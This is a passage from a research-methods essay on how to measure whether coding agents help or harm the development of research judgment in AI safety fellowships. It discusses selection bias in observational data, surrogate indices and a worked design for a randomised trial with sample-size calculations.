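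Difference-in-differences can help a little here. Some mentors will start encouraging fellows to use agents between two cohorts and others won't, so researchers could compare how much fellows' results changed between cohorts in each group. This removes any lasting difference between the mentors, such as one being a better teacher. It doesn't remove differences that appear at the same time as the new policy. A mentor may turn to agents because they have moved to a larger project, and the announcement may attract different applicants. Fellows are also unevenly spread among mentors. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream, has supervised about 60, and if he changed his policy the result might mostly reflect his stream.

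### Heavy users against light users

Logs of agent use would allow a more direct comparison, between fellows who delegate a lot and fellows who delegate little. Unfortunately, fellows decide this for themselves:

observed gap = gap at the start + true effect of agents

Suppose the fellows who become heavy users start 0.3 standard deviations ahead in taste, perhaps because ambitious people try new tools first. Suppose also that heavy use reduces what they learn by 0.2. At the end they are still ahead:

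0.3 + (−0.2) = +0.1

The programme would report that agents help slightly when they actually do harm. The opposite error is also possible if people who struggle with research rely on agents more. Heavy users might then start 0.3 behind light users, and a true benefit of 0.2 would look like a harm of 0.1.

Adjusting for application scores would remove only part of the head start. If the scores capture 25% of the variation in taste, the comparison would still show roughly +0.03.

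Admission adds another kind of selection, because AI can make an application look better than the applicant's judgment warrants. Suppose taste averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, both among applicants who use AI and among those who don't. A portfolio's score equals the applicant's taste, plus 8 points if AI helped to prepare it, and the programme admits everyone who scores at least 65.

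| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average taste of applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Taste needed to reach 65 | 65 | 57 |
| Share admitted | 7% | 24% |
| Average taste of those admitted | 69 | 63 |

If two applicants' portfolios both score 70, the one who used AI has a taste of 62 and the other has a taste of 70. If the admitted AI users later use agents heavily, they will probably finish the programme with less taste than the other fellows, even if agents have no effect on taste. Real portfolios also reflect luck, which would shrink the gap between the admitted groups. If luck varied as much as taste, and the programme raised its admission threshold to keep admitting 7% of applicants who didn't use AI, the admitted AI users would be about 3 points behind in taste on average, instead of 6.

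In summer 2026, 393 applicants to MATS took a research-taste test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives an average score of 64.2 for the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI, and 64.4 for the top tier. Streams ranked only 3 of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top tier, so most of the flagged applicants gained little from their scores. Applicants who misused AI without being flagged may have done better.

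MATS forbids language models in applications unless a task allows them, but a detector marked at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of applicants (MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*). The detector makes mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to polish their English, and using AI for an application isn't the same as using it for research. But the share is large enough that researchers studying heavy users need to account for how those fellows were admitted.

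These two kinds of selection distort the comparison in opposite directions when heavy AI users are also the more ambitious applicants, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Applicants on either side of the admission line

Economists often study selective programmes with regression discontinuity, which compares people who barely got in with people who barely missed. If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70, applicants with 69 and 71 should be nearly alike, and chance largely decides which of them get in. A jump in later outcomes at the cutoff is then good evidence of the programme's effect.

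Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff measures the effect of the whole fellowship rather than the effect of coding agents. Admitted fellows get mentors, a stipend, computing and colleagues as well as any agents the programme provides, and rejected applicants can use agents at home. A large jump in outcomes at the cutoff would show that the fellowship works, but not whether agents helped or hindered. If the jump differed between an early cohort and a later one, any other change between the cohorts could also explain the difference.

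MATS doesn't have a suitable cutoff anyway. The closest is the score threshold for reaching the streams, but 14 people got past it because of high coding scores, and 133 because a language model recommended them to particular streams (MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*). The bigger problem is that clearing the cutoff barely changed an applicant's chance of a place. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring empirical applicants who had advanced in the ordinary way. If clearing the cutoff raised the chance of a place by 5 percentage points and the fellowship improved taste by half a standard deviation, the jump in taste at the cutoff would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations, far too small to detect.

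Researchers could instead compare the last people to get an offer from each stream with the first people on its waiting list. This comparison is closer to the real decision, but each stream would contribute only a few people. The streams' rankings also follow the central score only loosely, with a median correlation of about 0.20 (MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses*), so researchers couldn't combine the streams as if they had all used the same standard.

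Within a year or two, some rejected applicants may also have completed a fellowship, which would make the programme look less useful than it is. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that streams ranked 15% of these returning applicants, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. Some MATS applicants were also under consideration for Anthropic's programme.

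Researchers could use a cutoff to estimate the effect of AI if the cutoff determined who got an agent. For example, a programme short of money might give agent subscriptions only to the fellows with the highest entry scores. But a programme willing to ration agents could assign them by lottery instead. A lottery would need fewer people for the same precision, and the result would apply to all the programme's fellows rather than just those near the cutoff.

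### Using the records to plan a trial

Existing records can provide initial estimates for calculating a trial's sample size. MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports that the applicants whom streams ranked averaged 54.2 on the MATS research-taste test, and the middle half scored between 49.9 and 60.1. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation is about 7.6, so an effect of *d* = 0.3 would be about 2.3 points.

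The test has two parts, whose scores correlate at 0.64. The Spearman–Brown formula, which treats them as equal halves, gives the whole test a reliability of 2 × 0.64 / 1.64, or 0.78. This probably overstates how reliably the test measures research taste in general, because both parts use the same scenario. Undetected cheating could also have inflated the correlation by raising both scores for the same people. MATS has not yet shown that high scorers become better researchers.

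The records also suggest that scores for research plans are a poor measure of taste, though they are convenient because every cohort writes the plans. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between these scores and mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 in cohort 7 to 0.11 and then 0.06 in later cohorts. The correlation with having published was close to zero in all three. Mentors' ratings and early publications are themselves imperfect measures of taste, so the plans may contain something useful that they miss, but a trial should not use plan scores as its main outcome without better evidence.

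The records can also suggest hypotheses for a trial to test. If weak programmers who get into MATS tend to have other strengths, agents might help them most, by removing the work that holds them back. But on the hands-on view, weak programmers have the most to learn from debugging, so they would lose the most by using agents. A trial could test this by recording everyone's coding score before assigning them to an arm and stating in advance that it will compare the effect of agents on strong and weak programmers.

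## Estimating slow effects from early measures

Taste usually takes years to mature, so a trial that ended with a three-month fellowship could measure the short-run effect correctly and still be wrong about the long-run effect. Research skill also doesn't always grow steadily. In Feldon and colleagues' four-year study of doctoral students, about 13% got worse before they got better.

### Growth curves that cross

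Suppose the invented fellowship keeps testing its members for two years. After three months the agent arm leads by 65 points to 62, as before. From then on, the hands-on fellows gain 2 points every three months and the agent arm gains 1, because the hands-on fellows know what tends to go wrong in an experiment and so learn more from each new one. Both arms have 68 points at one year, and at two years the hands-on arm leads by 76 to 72.

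That is only one possibility. The table shows the agent arm's lead in points under four of them:

| What happens after the fellowship | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent arm keeps its head start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The head start fades | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent arm goes on learning faster | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| The hands-on arm learns faster and overtakes | 3 | 0 | −4 |

At three months, nobody could tell whether AI assistance had given juniors a one-time head start or a lasting increase in how fast they learn. The lasting increase would be worth far more over a career.

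*Statistical points and pitfalls*, a guide to growth modelling in medical education, explains that two rounds of testing show how much people changed, but that it takes at least three to show the shape of the curve. *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences* says two rounds are still enough to estimate an experiment's average effect. Tests at the start and end of the fellowship can therefore estimate the average effect at three months. A test at two years would show whether any lead had lasted, and another at one year would help show when it changed.

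Even then, small changes would be hard to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, two rounds correlate at 0.6, and all 60 people in each arm come back, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the lead extends about 3.2 points each way. A swing from 3 points ahead to 4 behind would be clear, but the study could easily miss a 3-point lead that fell to zero.

The effects may also change differently over time for different skills. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* describes REDI, a preschool programme whose gains in vocabulary and early reading skills faded after children started school, while its social and emotional benefits lasted through elementary school. Agents might likewise give juniors a brief advantage in designing experiments and a lasting disadvantage in interpreting them, or the reverse. The follow-up should therefore report each part of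 taste separately.

After the fellowship, both arms will presumably use whatever tools they like. A two-year follow-up therefore measures the lasting effect of three months of different training, rather than the effect of two years of delegation. Karamanis worries about people who delegate throughout their doctorate, and we could learn little about them from a tie between the arms at two years.

### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

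Waiting two years for an answer is expensive, and fellowship directors have to set their rules now. Economists and medical researchers often use a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a much later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Records from the next nine years showed that the programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. They set these long-run results aside and tried to recover that figure from early data.

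They first took data on 13,725 people from three other Californian sites, ignoring who had received the programme there. They estimated how employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters, along with background characteristics, predicted employment over the full nine years. They then applied this formula to everyone in Riverside and compared the average predictions for the programme and control groups.

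| Estimate of the effect on employment | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| True nine-year effect | 6.4 |
| Average effect in the first six quarters, assumed to last | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index using one quarter | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index using three quarters | 4.2 |
| Surrogate index using six quarters | 6.1 |

The programme's early effect was large and then shrank, so assuming it would last gave an estimate nearly twice the correct one. The index did better because the other sites' records showed how well early employment usually predicts later employment.

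In its simplest form, the calculation is:

predicted late effect = (weight 1 × early effect on measure 1) + (weight 2 × early effect on measure 2) + …

Each early measure's weight is the number of extra points on the late outcome associated with one extra point on that measure, holding the other measures fixed. The weights come from data on people whose late outcomes are already known.

An index based on the first six quarters estimated GAIN's long-term effect well, but Athey and colleagues could tell only because they could compare the estimate with the actual effect. An index based on the first quarter alone would have missed most of it. A test at the end of a three-month fellowship might be more like GAIN's first quarter than its sixth, and nobody yet has the data to find out.

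### What the early measure has to capture

Besides random assignment, the method needs the treatment to affect the late outcome only through the early measures, a condition the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989. If an agent-arm fellow and a hands-on fellow have the same early scores, we should then expect them to have the same taste two years later.

The crossing curves violate this condition. Suppose past records show that each extra point at three months goes with 0.6 extra points at two years. The agent arm's 3-point lead at three months then predicts a two-year lead of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points, but the true result is −4. The index gets even the direction wrong because the three-month test did not measure the hands-on fellows' greater ability to learn from later experiments.

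Unmeasured causes of both the early measures and the late outcome can also bias the index. For example, ambitious juniors may do well on the early test and also work harder for the next two years. An index fitted to their records would then exaggerate the benefit of raising the early score. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this problem can arise even when the early measures capture every route from treatment to outcome. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early measure but harms the late outcome.

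The method also assumes that early measures predict the late outcome in the same way for the people in the trial as for the people whose data were used to set the weights. This assumption seems not to have held in GAIN, where employment in Riverside ended up about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with similar early records. The estimate was still good, probably because a shortfall that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when they are compared. A difference in the weights would not cancel out in this way.

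With six quarters of data, the results fit Prentice's condition well. Once Athey and colleagues accounted for the early records, being in the programme group made a difference of only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. But when they used the early data without assuming the condition, they could only narrow the effect to between −18.6 and 12.4 points, so almost all of the method's apparent precision comes from that assumption.

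### Why publications and citations fail

Publication counts can be a misleading surrogate for taste, even though papers are public and easy to count, because agents can increase the number of papers without improving anyone's judgment. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising, where clicks on an informative advertisement predict purchases, but clickbait gets clicks without making anyone want the product.

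Suppose that among past fellows who wrote their own code, each extra paper in the first year was associated with a taste score 4 points higher at two years. If agents let fellows publish half a paper more on average but don't change their taste, an index based on papers would predict a 2-point gain when the true effect is zero.

The increase in output may well be this large. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared scientists who began using language models in their writing with similar scientists who didn't. Users' output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the preprint archive. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the data end in June 2024, before today's agents. More complex prose also stopped being a good sign in AI-assisted papers, where it went with a lower chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue. In papers written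 without AI, it went with a higher chance.

This problem can arise even when AI-assisted papers are good, as with Karamanis's Bob, who published a solid paper. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), based on 69,209 articles in health informatics, argues that AI help is not simply a marker of weaker scholarship. That may be right, but it would not remove the problem.

Citations look better, since they at least depend on other people using the work. *A Measure of Research Taste* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) proposes a citation measure that balances the impact of someone's papers against how many they publish, so that publishing more isn't automatically an advantage. This measure would penalise a junior who used agents to produce many minor papers, but it wouldn't show whether the junior or the agent had picked the topic of a successful one.

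*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure the taste of AI models, scores it by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. The team started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They ranked these by citations per month over the first 15 months, then asked models to choose between pairs of the underlying ideas without seeing the results. The models' rankings matched the citation ranking poorly.

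The team itself calls citation velocity a flawed measure. It may reflect access to computing or the authors' prestige more than taste. The set also includes only papers successful enough to be published, so the test can't show whether someone recognises an idea that won't work. No people took the test, so nobody knows whether good researchers would score well.

Those doubts are stronger for a fellowship. A fellow with a famous mentor and a large computing budget will collect citations regardless of their own judgment. Randomisation would spread famous mentors evenly across the arms, but it wouldn't stop agents from raising citations directly. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), models saw the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and had to pick the one with more citations. GPT-5.4 was right 82% of the time, and a much smaller model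 trained for the task was right 83%. This task is easier than *TastyBench*'s, because abstracts usually mention results and the pairs had clearly different citation counts. Still, a junior could ask such a model which of two projects will be more popular and follow its advice without learning why.

Comparing juniors' ideas with what the field later publishes has a related weakness, because a junior who saw an important problem that everybody else ignored would score badly. *IdeaTaste* scores AI proposals this way, but treats a match as agreement with the community's choices, not as proof of quality.

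### Early measures that might pass

No single test is likely to satisfy Prentice's condition, so the best approach is to measure every route by which agents could plausibly affect later taste. Athey and colleagues make the same point about education, which can raise earnings through mathematical, language and social skills. An index with only a mathematics score misses the other two. Several imperfect tests of one skill are also better than a single test, because each captures something the others miss.

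For a fellowship, the obvious early measures are unaided tests of prediction, experimental design and interpretation, including questions about faulty results. These tests measure what a junior can do now, but the curves cross because people learn at different speeds. The researchers could try to measure learning speed directly by giving fellows a day of small, unfamiliar problems, showing them the correct answer after each one, and recording how much they improve between morning and evening.

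In their boot camp paper, Feldon and colleagues cite evidence that doctoral students make little progress in experimental design or data analysis until they can use the research literature well and write testable hypotheses. If research taste develops in a similar order, the quality of a junior's hypotheses at three months might predict the quality of their experimental designs at two years better than their early designs do.

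Fellows who spent three months delegating may also go on delegating more than the others, which could slow their learning even if both arms left with equal skill. A short survey at six months could record how much of their code agents write. It should also ask about colleagues, because in Feldon and colleagues' four-year study, students whose labs had postdoctoral researchers active in discussions were about four times as likely to improve steadily. If agents help fellows publish, and publications get them into better labs, the publications could improve their later taste without being a measure of it.

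### Checking the index on past fellows

A programme could begin with fellows whose early scores it already has. It would pay all of them to return two years later for a new unaided test, and ask raters to judge the projects they had since chosen for themselves. An opt-in survey like the one MATS sent its alumni couldn't replace this, because the answers are self-reported. With 120 fellows, a correlation of 0.3 between early and late scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.45. That interval is narrow enough to help discard useless measures, but too wide to weight the remaining ones reliably.

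A high correlation wouldn't establish Prentice's condition, however, because early scores could predict late ones very well within each arm even as the arms moved apart. The researchers need at least one randomised cohort with both early and late results to check whether the arm still predicts late scores among people with equal early scores. With 60 people per arm and the same assumptions as before, this check would have a margin of error of about 2.9 points. It would detect the leftover difference in the crossing-curves case, which is −4 − 1.8 = −5.8 points, but might miss a difference of 2 points, so a misleading measure could still pass.

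One successful check would also be weak evidence that the index is reliable. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the method on 200 past experiments at Netflix, where long-term results were available for comparison. Research training has no similar collection of past experiments, so the first randomised fellowship would still need the full two years to produce its result, and its index would mainly help later studies.

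### Tools that change during the follow-up

By the time that answer arrives, the agents it describes will probably be out of use. This is already a problem for shorter studies. In an audit of 40 records, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that the newest model named in a study was typically about nine months old when the study appeared. Randomised trials are especially slow. Among medical studies that named a model family, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that 62% of randomised trials had tested a discontinued one, compared with 16% of preprints.

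*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* points out that an old result remains a valid measurement of what happened, and only claims about current tools need updating. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that about half of the abstracts it audited drew conclusions that were too broad, referring to "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A fellowship study should report which agents its fellows used and which tasks they handed over.

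Results about how many experiments a junior can run will date quickly, because that number depends heavily on how good the agent is, but what a junior loses by never debugging may be much the same with a 2028 agent as with a 2026 one. *Trials of Intervention Principles*, a proposal for testing health apps, recommends evaluating the principle behind a tool and letting the software improve during the trial. Here the principle would be that an agent writes and debugs the code while the junior decides what to run. Fellows could then upgrade their agents freely, which would remove one reason to break the study's rules. But if new agents begin to choose the experiments too, the junior is delegating something different, and the old result no longer applies.

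Changing AI tools could make the surrogate index less accurate, because its weights come from earlier fellows. The ability to spot a bug by eye, for example, might predict good research in 2027 but matter much less in 2029 if agents have become reliable at catching bugs. The changes won't bias the comparison within a cohort, because fellows in both arms work during the same two years.

Randomising several successive cohorts would show how quickly the evidence goes out of date. If the agent arm's lead at three months stayed near 3 points across four cohorts while the agents improved, the first cohort's two-year result would be a reasonable guide for new fellows. If the lead rose from 3 points to 8, or fell to −2, directors would have good reason to distrust the older result.

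## A worked design for a randomised study in fellowships

Nobody has run the study proposed here, but some current trials come close. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes an experiment that gives social scientists access to the coding agent Claude Code and measures their productivity. Anthropic had published no results by May 2026. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla registered a trial with doctoral students and junior economists that will last 24 to 26 months, in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026).

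Both trials give one group something extra, which is easier than taking something away. Only 20% of the 1,260 social scientists in Anthropic's survey regularly used coding agents, so free access could change the way many of them work. Most junior machine learning researchers probably use an agent already, so a fellowship study has to restrict agent use in one arm.

### The arms

The study compares two 12-week arms. Fellows in the agent arm may delegate all their coding to an AI agent. Fellows in the hands-on arm write and debug their own code with help from a restricted chatbot, like the one in Balepur and colleagues' trial. The chatbot can explain errors and methods but can't see a fellow's files or write parts of an experiment.

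The arms should otherwise be as similar as possible. Fellows in both arms can use the chatbot to read papers and discuss ideas, but they decide which experiments to run and write the conclusions themselves. Mentors tell all fellows that the aim is to become a better researcher, not to produce results quickly.

Both arms also get the same computing budget, which has to be generous. If fellows in the agent arm ran out after six experiments, the study couldn't show what they would have learned from fifteen. Baig and colleagues report that the projects professional researchers pitched to Anthropic's fellows allowed $15,000 a month for one or two people.

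In an optional third arm, fellows would use agents but, before each run, would have to read the code and write down a predicted result with a probability. This combines the remedy in *outrunning your headlights* with some of the close contact with code that Karamanis values. Some evidence supports rules like these. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

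But three of those four gains were 0.22 or less, and detecting a difference of 0.2 between two arms takes about 390 people in each. The third arm would also practise predicting results every week, which is what the main test measures, so a higher score might partly reflect familiarity with the format.

Even a clear gain would not show which rule had worked. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) is a protocol for testing what people can do alone after checking facts with AI. Trattner notes that randomising a package of features estimates only the effect of the whole package, and that making people record a judgment first doesn't prove they read the evidence. The third arm is worth adding only if several fellowships join the study.

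### Assigning fellows

Mentors choose their fellows in the usual way. Each fellow then writes a one-page project plan before learning which arm they are in. Fellows can still change projects later, and the plan is the baseline for measuring any change in ambition.

The researchers next sort fellows into blocks of four with similar mentors and projects. One block might contain four people who run interpretability experiments on small models and meet their mentors weekly. A computer randomly assigns two of them to each arm. Without blocks, chance could put most of the fellows with attentive mentors in the same arm. Fellows who share a mentor should be in the same block where possible, so that the study can compare them with each other.

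Blocks can also group people by starting ability. *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity* (Huang, Long and Pi, 2025) describes a registered trial that randomises more than 400 students within groups of similar pre-test scores. This would help a fellowship compare how agents affect strong and weak programmers, although the estimate for each group would use only part of the sample.

### Defining the effect

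Using a tool for months may change how people work with it and how well they work without it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose estimating four separate effects.

Suppose that in week 12 every fellow takes one test alone and then a similar test with an agent. The average scores might be:

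| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on arm | 62 | 70 |
| Agent arm | 65 | 75 |

The four effects are then:

immediate effect = 70 − 62 = 8

habituation effect = 75 − 70 = 5

global effect = 75 − 62 = 13

skilling effect = 65 − 62 = 3

The immediate effect is what an agent adds when someone first gets it. The habituation effect is what 12 weeks of use adds to that, and the global effect is the sum of the two. The dispute about taste concerns the skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the agent with people who never had it. Comparing the two arms' everyday work would estimate something closer to the global effect, which in this example is more than four times as large as the skilling effect.

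A negative immediate effect and a positive habituation effect would mean that fellows needed time to learn to work with an agent, and a programme could respond by training them in the first week.

These definitions fit a fellowship imperfectly. The hands-on arm has a chatbot, and many of its members will have used agents before they arrived, so the study estimates the effect of 12 weeks of delegation compared with 12 weeks of limited help. Wang and Baiocchi also developed their method for algorithms that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial. They say language models often fall outside this scope but that the same concepts apply.

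To estimate all four effects over time, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a stepped double wedge. In this design, some people always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest either gain it or lose it partway through. With 12 weekly steps, there would be 24 schedules. If 300 fellows took part, each schedule would have 12 or 13 people, and everyone would need a test every week.

Wang and Baiocchi suggest that trials with few participants consider a plain two-group design, which estimates the global effect more efficiently but doesn't normally provide the other three. A fellowship should use two groups, because giving both groups a test with an agent and a test without one provides those three effects at week 12. The unaided test should come first so that the aided one can't affect it. The immediate effect will then include any gain from practice or loss from tiredness between the tests, but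 the skilling effect won't.

### What the fellows take, and when

| Measure | Who takes it | When | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 predictions of experiment results, without AI | Everyone | Weeks 0 and 12, month 9, year 2 | Primary outcome at week 12 |
| Two half-page proposals, written without AI | Everyone | Weeks 0 and 12, month 9, year 2 | Secondary |
| Ten experiment reports, some with hidden faults, without AI | Everyone | Weeks 0 and 12, month 9, year 2 | Secondary |
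| A short prediction test with an agent | Everyone | Week 12 | Secondary |
| Two half-day problems with the same coding agent | 60 people per arm | Weeks 0 and 12 | Subsample |
| Experiments completed, hours, computing and tool logs | Everyone | Throughout | To help explain the results |

The prediction test is the primary outcome because it has right answers and needs no raters. This choice depends on a pilot showing that people with a recent record of good experiments outscore beginners. The researchers would use the Brier score, which rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, and would also report plain accuracy. They would prepare four sets of 100 questions and rotate them so that each set appears equally often in each round and in each arm.

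Four raters who don't know which arm a proposal came from score it separately for importance and feasibility. The fixed-agent problems are too expensive and too noisy to use for more than a subsample. With 60 people per arm and the reliability of 0.46 assumed earlier for two problems, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.75 standard deviations.

Month 9 falls six months after the fellowship ends, when a small head start might already have faded. The year 2 test covers the slower changes that have no early proxy yet. Trattner points out that taking tests is a form of practice. Both arms get the same amount of this practice, so it doesn't favour either, but the researchers should keep the answers secret until after the last round.

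Somebody has to supervise every unaided test the fellows take, including the later ones. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had been allowed to use AI while studying were more likely to break the rules of the test that followed, by 9.6 percentage points according to the students' own reports. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra rule-breaking could account for about a fifth of the AI group's apparent gain on that test. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

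### How many fellows it takes

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed is approximately:

n per arm = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance. If the true effect is *d* = 0.4, the average member of the better arm scores above about 66% of the other arm, and each arm needs 98 people. Real conditions change that number:

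| Condition | Calculation | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, everyone keeps to their arm | 15.7 / 0.4² | 98 |
| The test has a reliability of 0.75 | 98 / 0.75 | 131 |
| Scores at weeks 0 and 12 correlate at 0.5 | 131 × (1 − 0.5²) | 98 |
| Agent use differs between arms by 80 points, not 100 | 98 / 0.8² | 153 |
| One fellow in ten misses the test | 153 / 0.9 | 170 |

Adjusting for the first test roughly makes up for the imperfect reliability of the second. The table also shows why proposals are a secondary outcome. If one proposal scored by four raters were the main measure, its reliability of 0.31 would raise the initial 98 to about 319.

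The study needs 340 fellows, 170 in each arm. Suppose a programme the size of MATS has 90 fellows doing experiments in each cohort and half of them agree to take part. At 45 people per cohort, the study would need eight cohorts. With three cohorts a year, the last would start 28 months after the first, and the last of the year 2 tests would take place four years and four months after the study began. If all 90 joined, four cohorts would be enough. Full participation is unlikely, though, because METR had trouble recruiting developers who would do even half of their work without AI. It would be better to run the study in several fellowships at once.

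The assumed reliability of 0.75 is optimistic. If juniors' true ability on the prediction test has a standard deviation of 5 points, 100 yes-or-no questions give a reliability of about 0.51, and reaching 0.75 would take nearly 290 questions. A less reliable test also makes the starting scores less useful. With a reliability of 0.51, the 153 in the table becomes about 266. If the standard deviation were 8.5 points, 100 questions would be enough to reach 0.75. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers may also give more information per question. A pilot before the first cohort is recruited would measure the test's actual reliability.

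An effect of 0.4 may be optimistic too. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. To detect an effect of 0.19 under the conditions in the table, the study would need about 1,510 fellows, or 34 cohorts of 45. One programme would need more than 11 years to run that many cohorts, so it can detect only a fairly large effect.

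A single small cohort can reliably detect only very large effects. Sun (2026), in *Team Production with AI*, registered a trial with 21 students in a summer programme for research assistants. If a fellowship of that size ran this study alone, the true effect would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting it, even with a perfect test of research taste.

### Fellows who share an office

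Hands-on fellows may start using agents because others in the building do. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as a new coding agent became available. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues in the same wider team had recently used it, and 82% higher when the engineer's own manager used it. These figures may overstate how much people influence one another, because colleagues resemble each other and face similar tasks. Still, mentors should agree not to open an agent to fix a hands-on fellow's code.

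Taste can also spread between the arms through conversation, which even complete tool logs wouldn't record. A hands-on fellow who has spent a week tracking down leaked test data may describe it at lunch, and a friend in the agent arm then learns the lesson without doing the debugging. If such conversations pass a fifth of one arm's advantage to the other, an effect of 0.4 shrinks to 0.32. Having only an 80-point difference in agent use between the arms reduces it further to 0.26, and each arm then needs about 240 people before allowing for dropout.

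Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole groups when participants influence each other. All of a mentor's fellows, or everyone in an office, would then be in the same arm. But people in a group tend to score alike, so each additional person provides less information. The required sample grows by this factor:

increase = 1 + (people per group − 1) × correlation within groups

With five fellows per mentor and a correlation of 0.1, each arm must grow by a factor of 1.4, from 153 people to about 215. With 45 fellows per office and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.2, and each arm needs 490 people in about 11 offices, which is more fellowship offices than most fields have.

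It seems better to randomise individuals and seat the two arms in separate rooms. Contractor and Reyes did this with supervisors in the rooms, and almost nobody in the group without AI access used AI, compared with about 70% of the other group. But they only had to supervise people for an hour, and a fellowship can't do that for 12 weeks.

The study could also measure how much the arms influence each other. Sun plans to put students who received different kinds of AI training into randomly chosen pairs. A fellowship could similarly seat a random quarter of its participants in mixed rooms and compare the hands-on fellows there with those in separate rooms. The estimate would be rough, but a large difference in agent use between the two kinds of room would be a sign that the main result was too small.

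### Is it fair to withhold agents?

A trial is easiest to defend when nobody knows which group will do better. We don't know which group will develop better taste, since some trials of AI help have found harm and others a benefit. But most people expect agents to help fellows finish more work, so a fellow in the hands-on arm might leave with a weaker paper and then compete for jobs with people who had agents. Fellows in the agent arm may also miss experience that would have made them better researchers.

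Fellows may overestimate what they would lose by working without AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had studied without AI guessed that using it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points. The actual effect was 3.9 points. But this result concerns learning rather than output, so it is not a reason to dismiss a fellow's worry about having fewer results to show an employer.

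Delayed access is a reasonable compromise. From week 13, the programme gives everyone in the hands-on arm an agent, training in using it and three months of paid access. It should also judge applications for any funded extension separately within each arm and accept the same share from both, so that nobody loses a year's funding because of a random draw. This also helps the study, because the arms might otherwise have different opportunities after the fellowship.

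Ending the restriction at week 6 would be kinder but would weaken the main result. If the effect grows steadily, it would be 0.2 by week 6 instead of 0.4, and the study would need four times as many people to detect it.

Fellows should hear about the study only after they have a place, and the programme should make clear that refusing won't affect how it treats them. Staff who don't supervise research should ask for consent, because a fellow may find it hard to say no to a mentor. Fellows who depend on an agent for medical reasons, such as an injury that makes typing painful, should not be randomised.

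### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the first cohort starts, the researchers should publish a plan that names one primary comparison: the difference between the agent and hands-on arms on the unaided prediction test at week 12. With three outcomes, three later tests and two comparisons involving the third arm, there would be 18 possible headline results. If agents made no difference and the results were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 60% of the time. The plan should also forbid stopping early because the combined result looks significant. Checking after each of eight cohorts and stopping at the first significant result would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to more than 15%.

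The plan also has to define a tie. Trattner warns that a statistically non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. To claim equality, researchers should state beforehand the largest difference they would ignore and check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. With 153 people tested in each arm, the interval would extend about 0.19 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so it would fit within a margin of 0.2 only if the two arms had almost identical scores. A good chance of showing equality within that margin would require about 430 people per arm. With 153 per arm, the study could use a margin of 0.35, but many directors would care about smaller differences.

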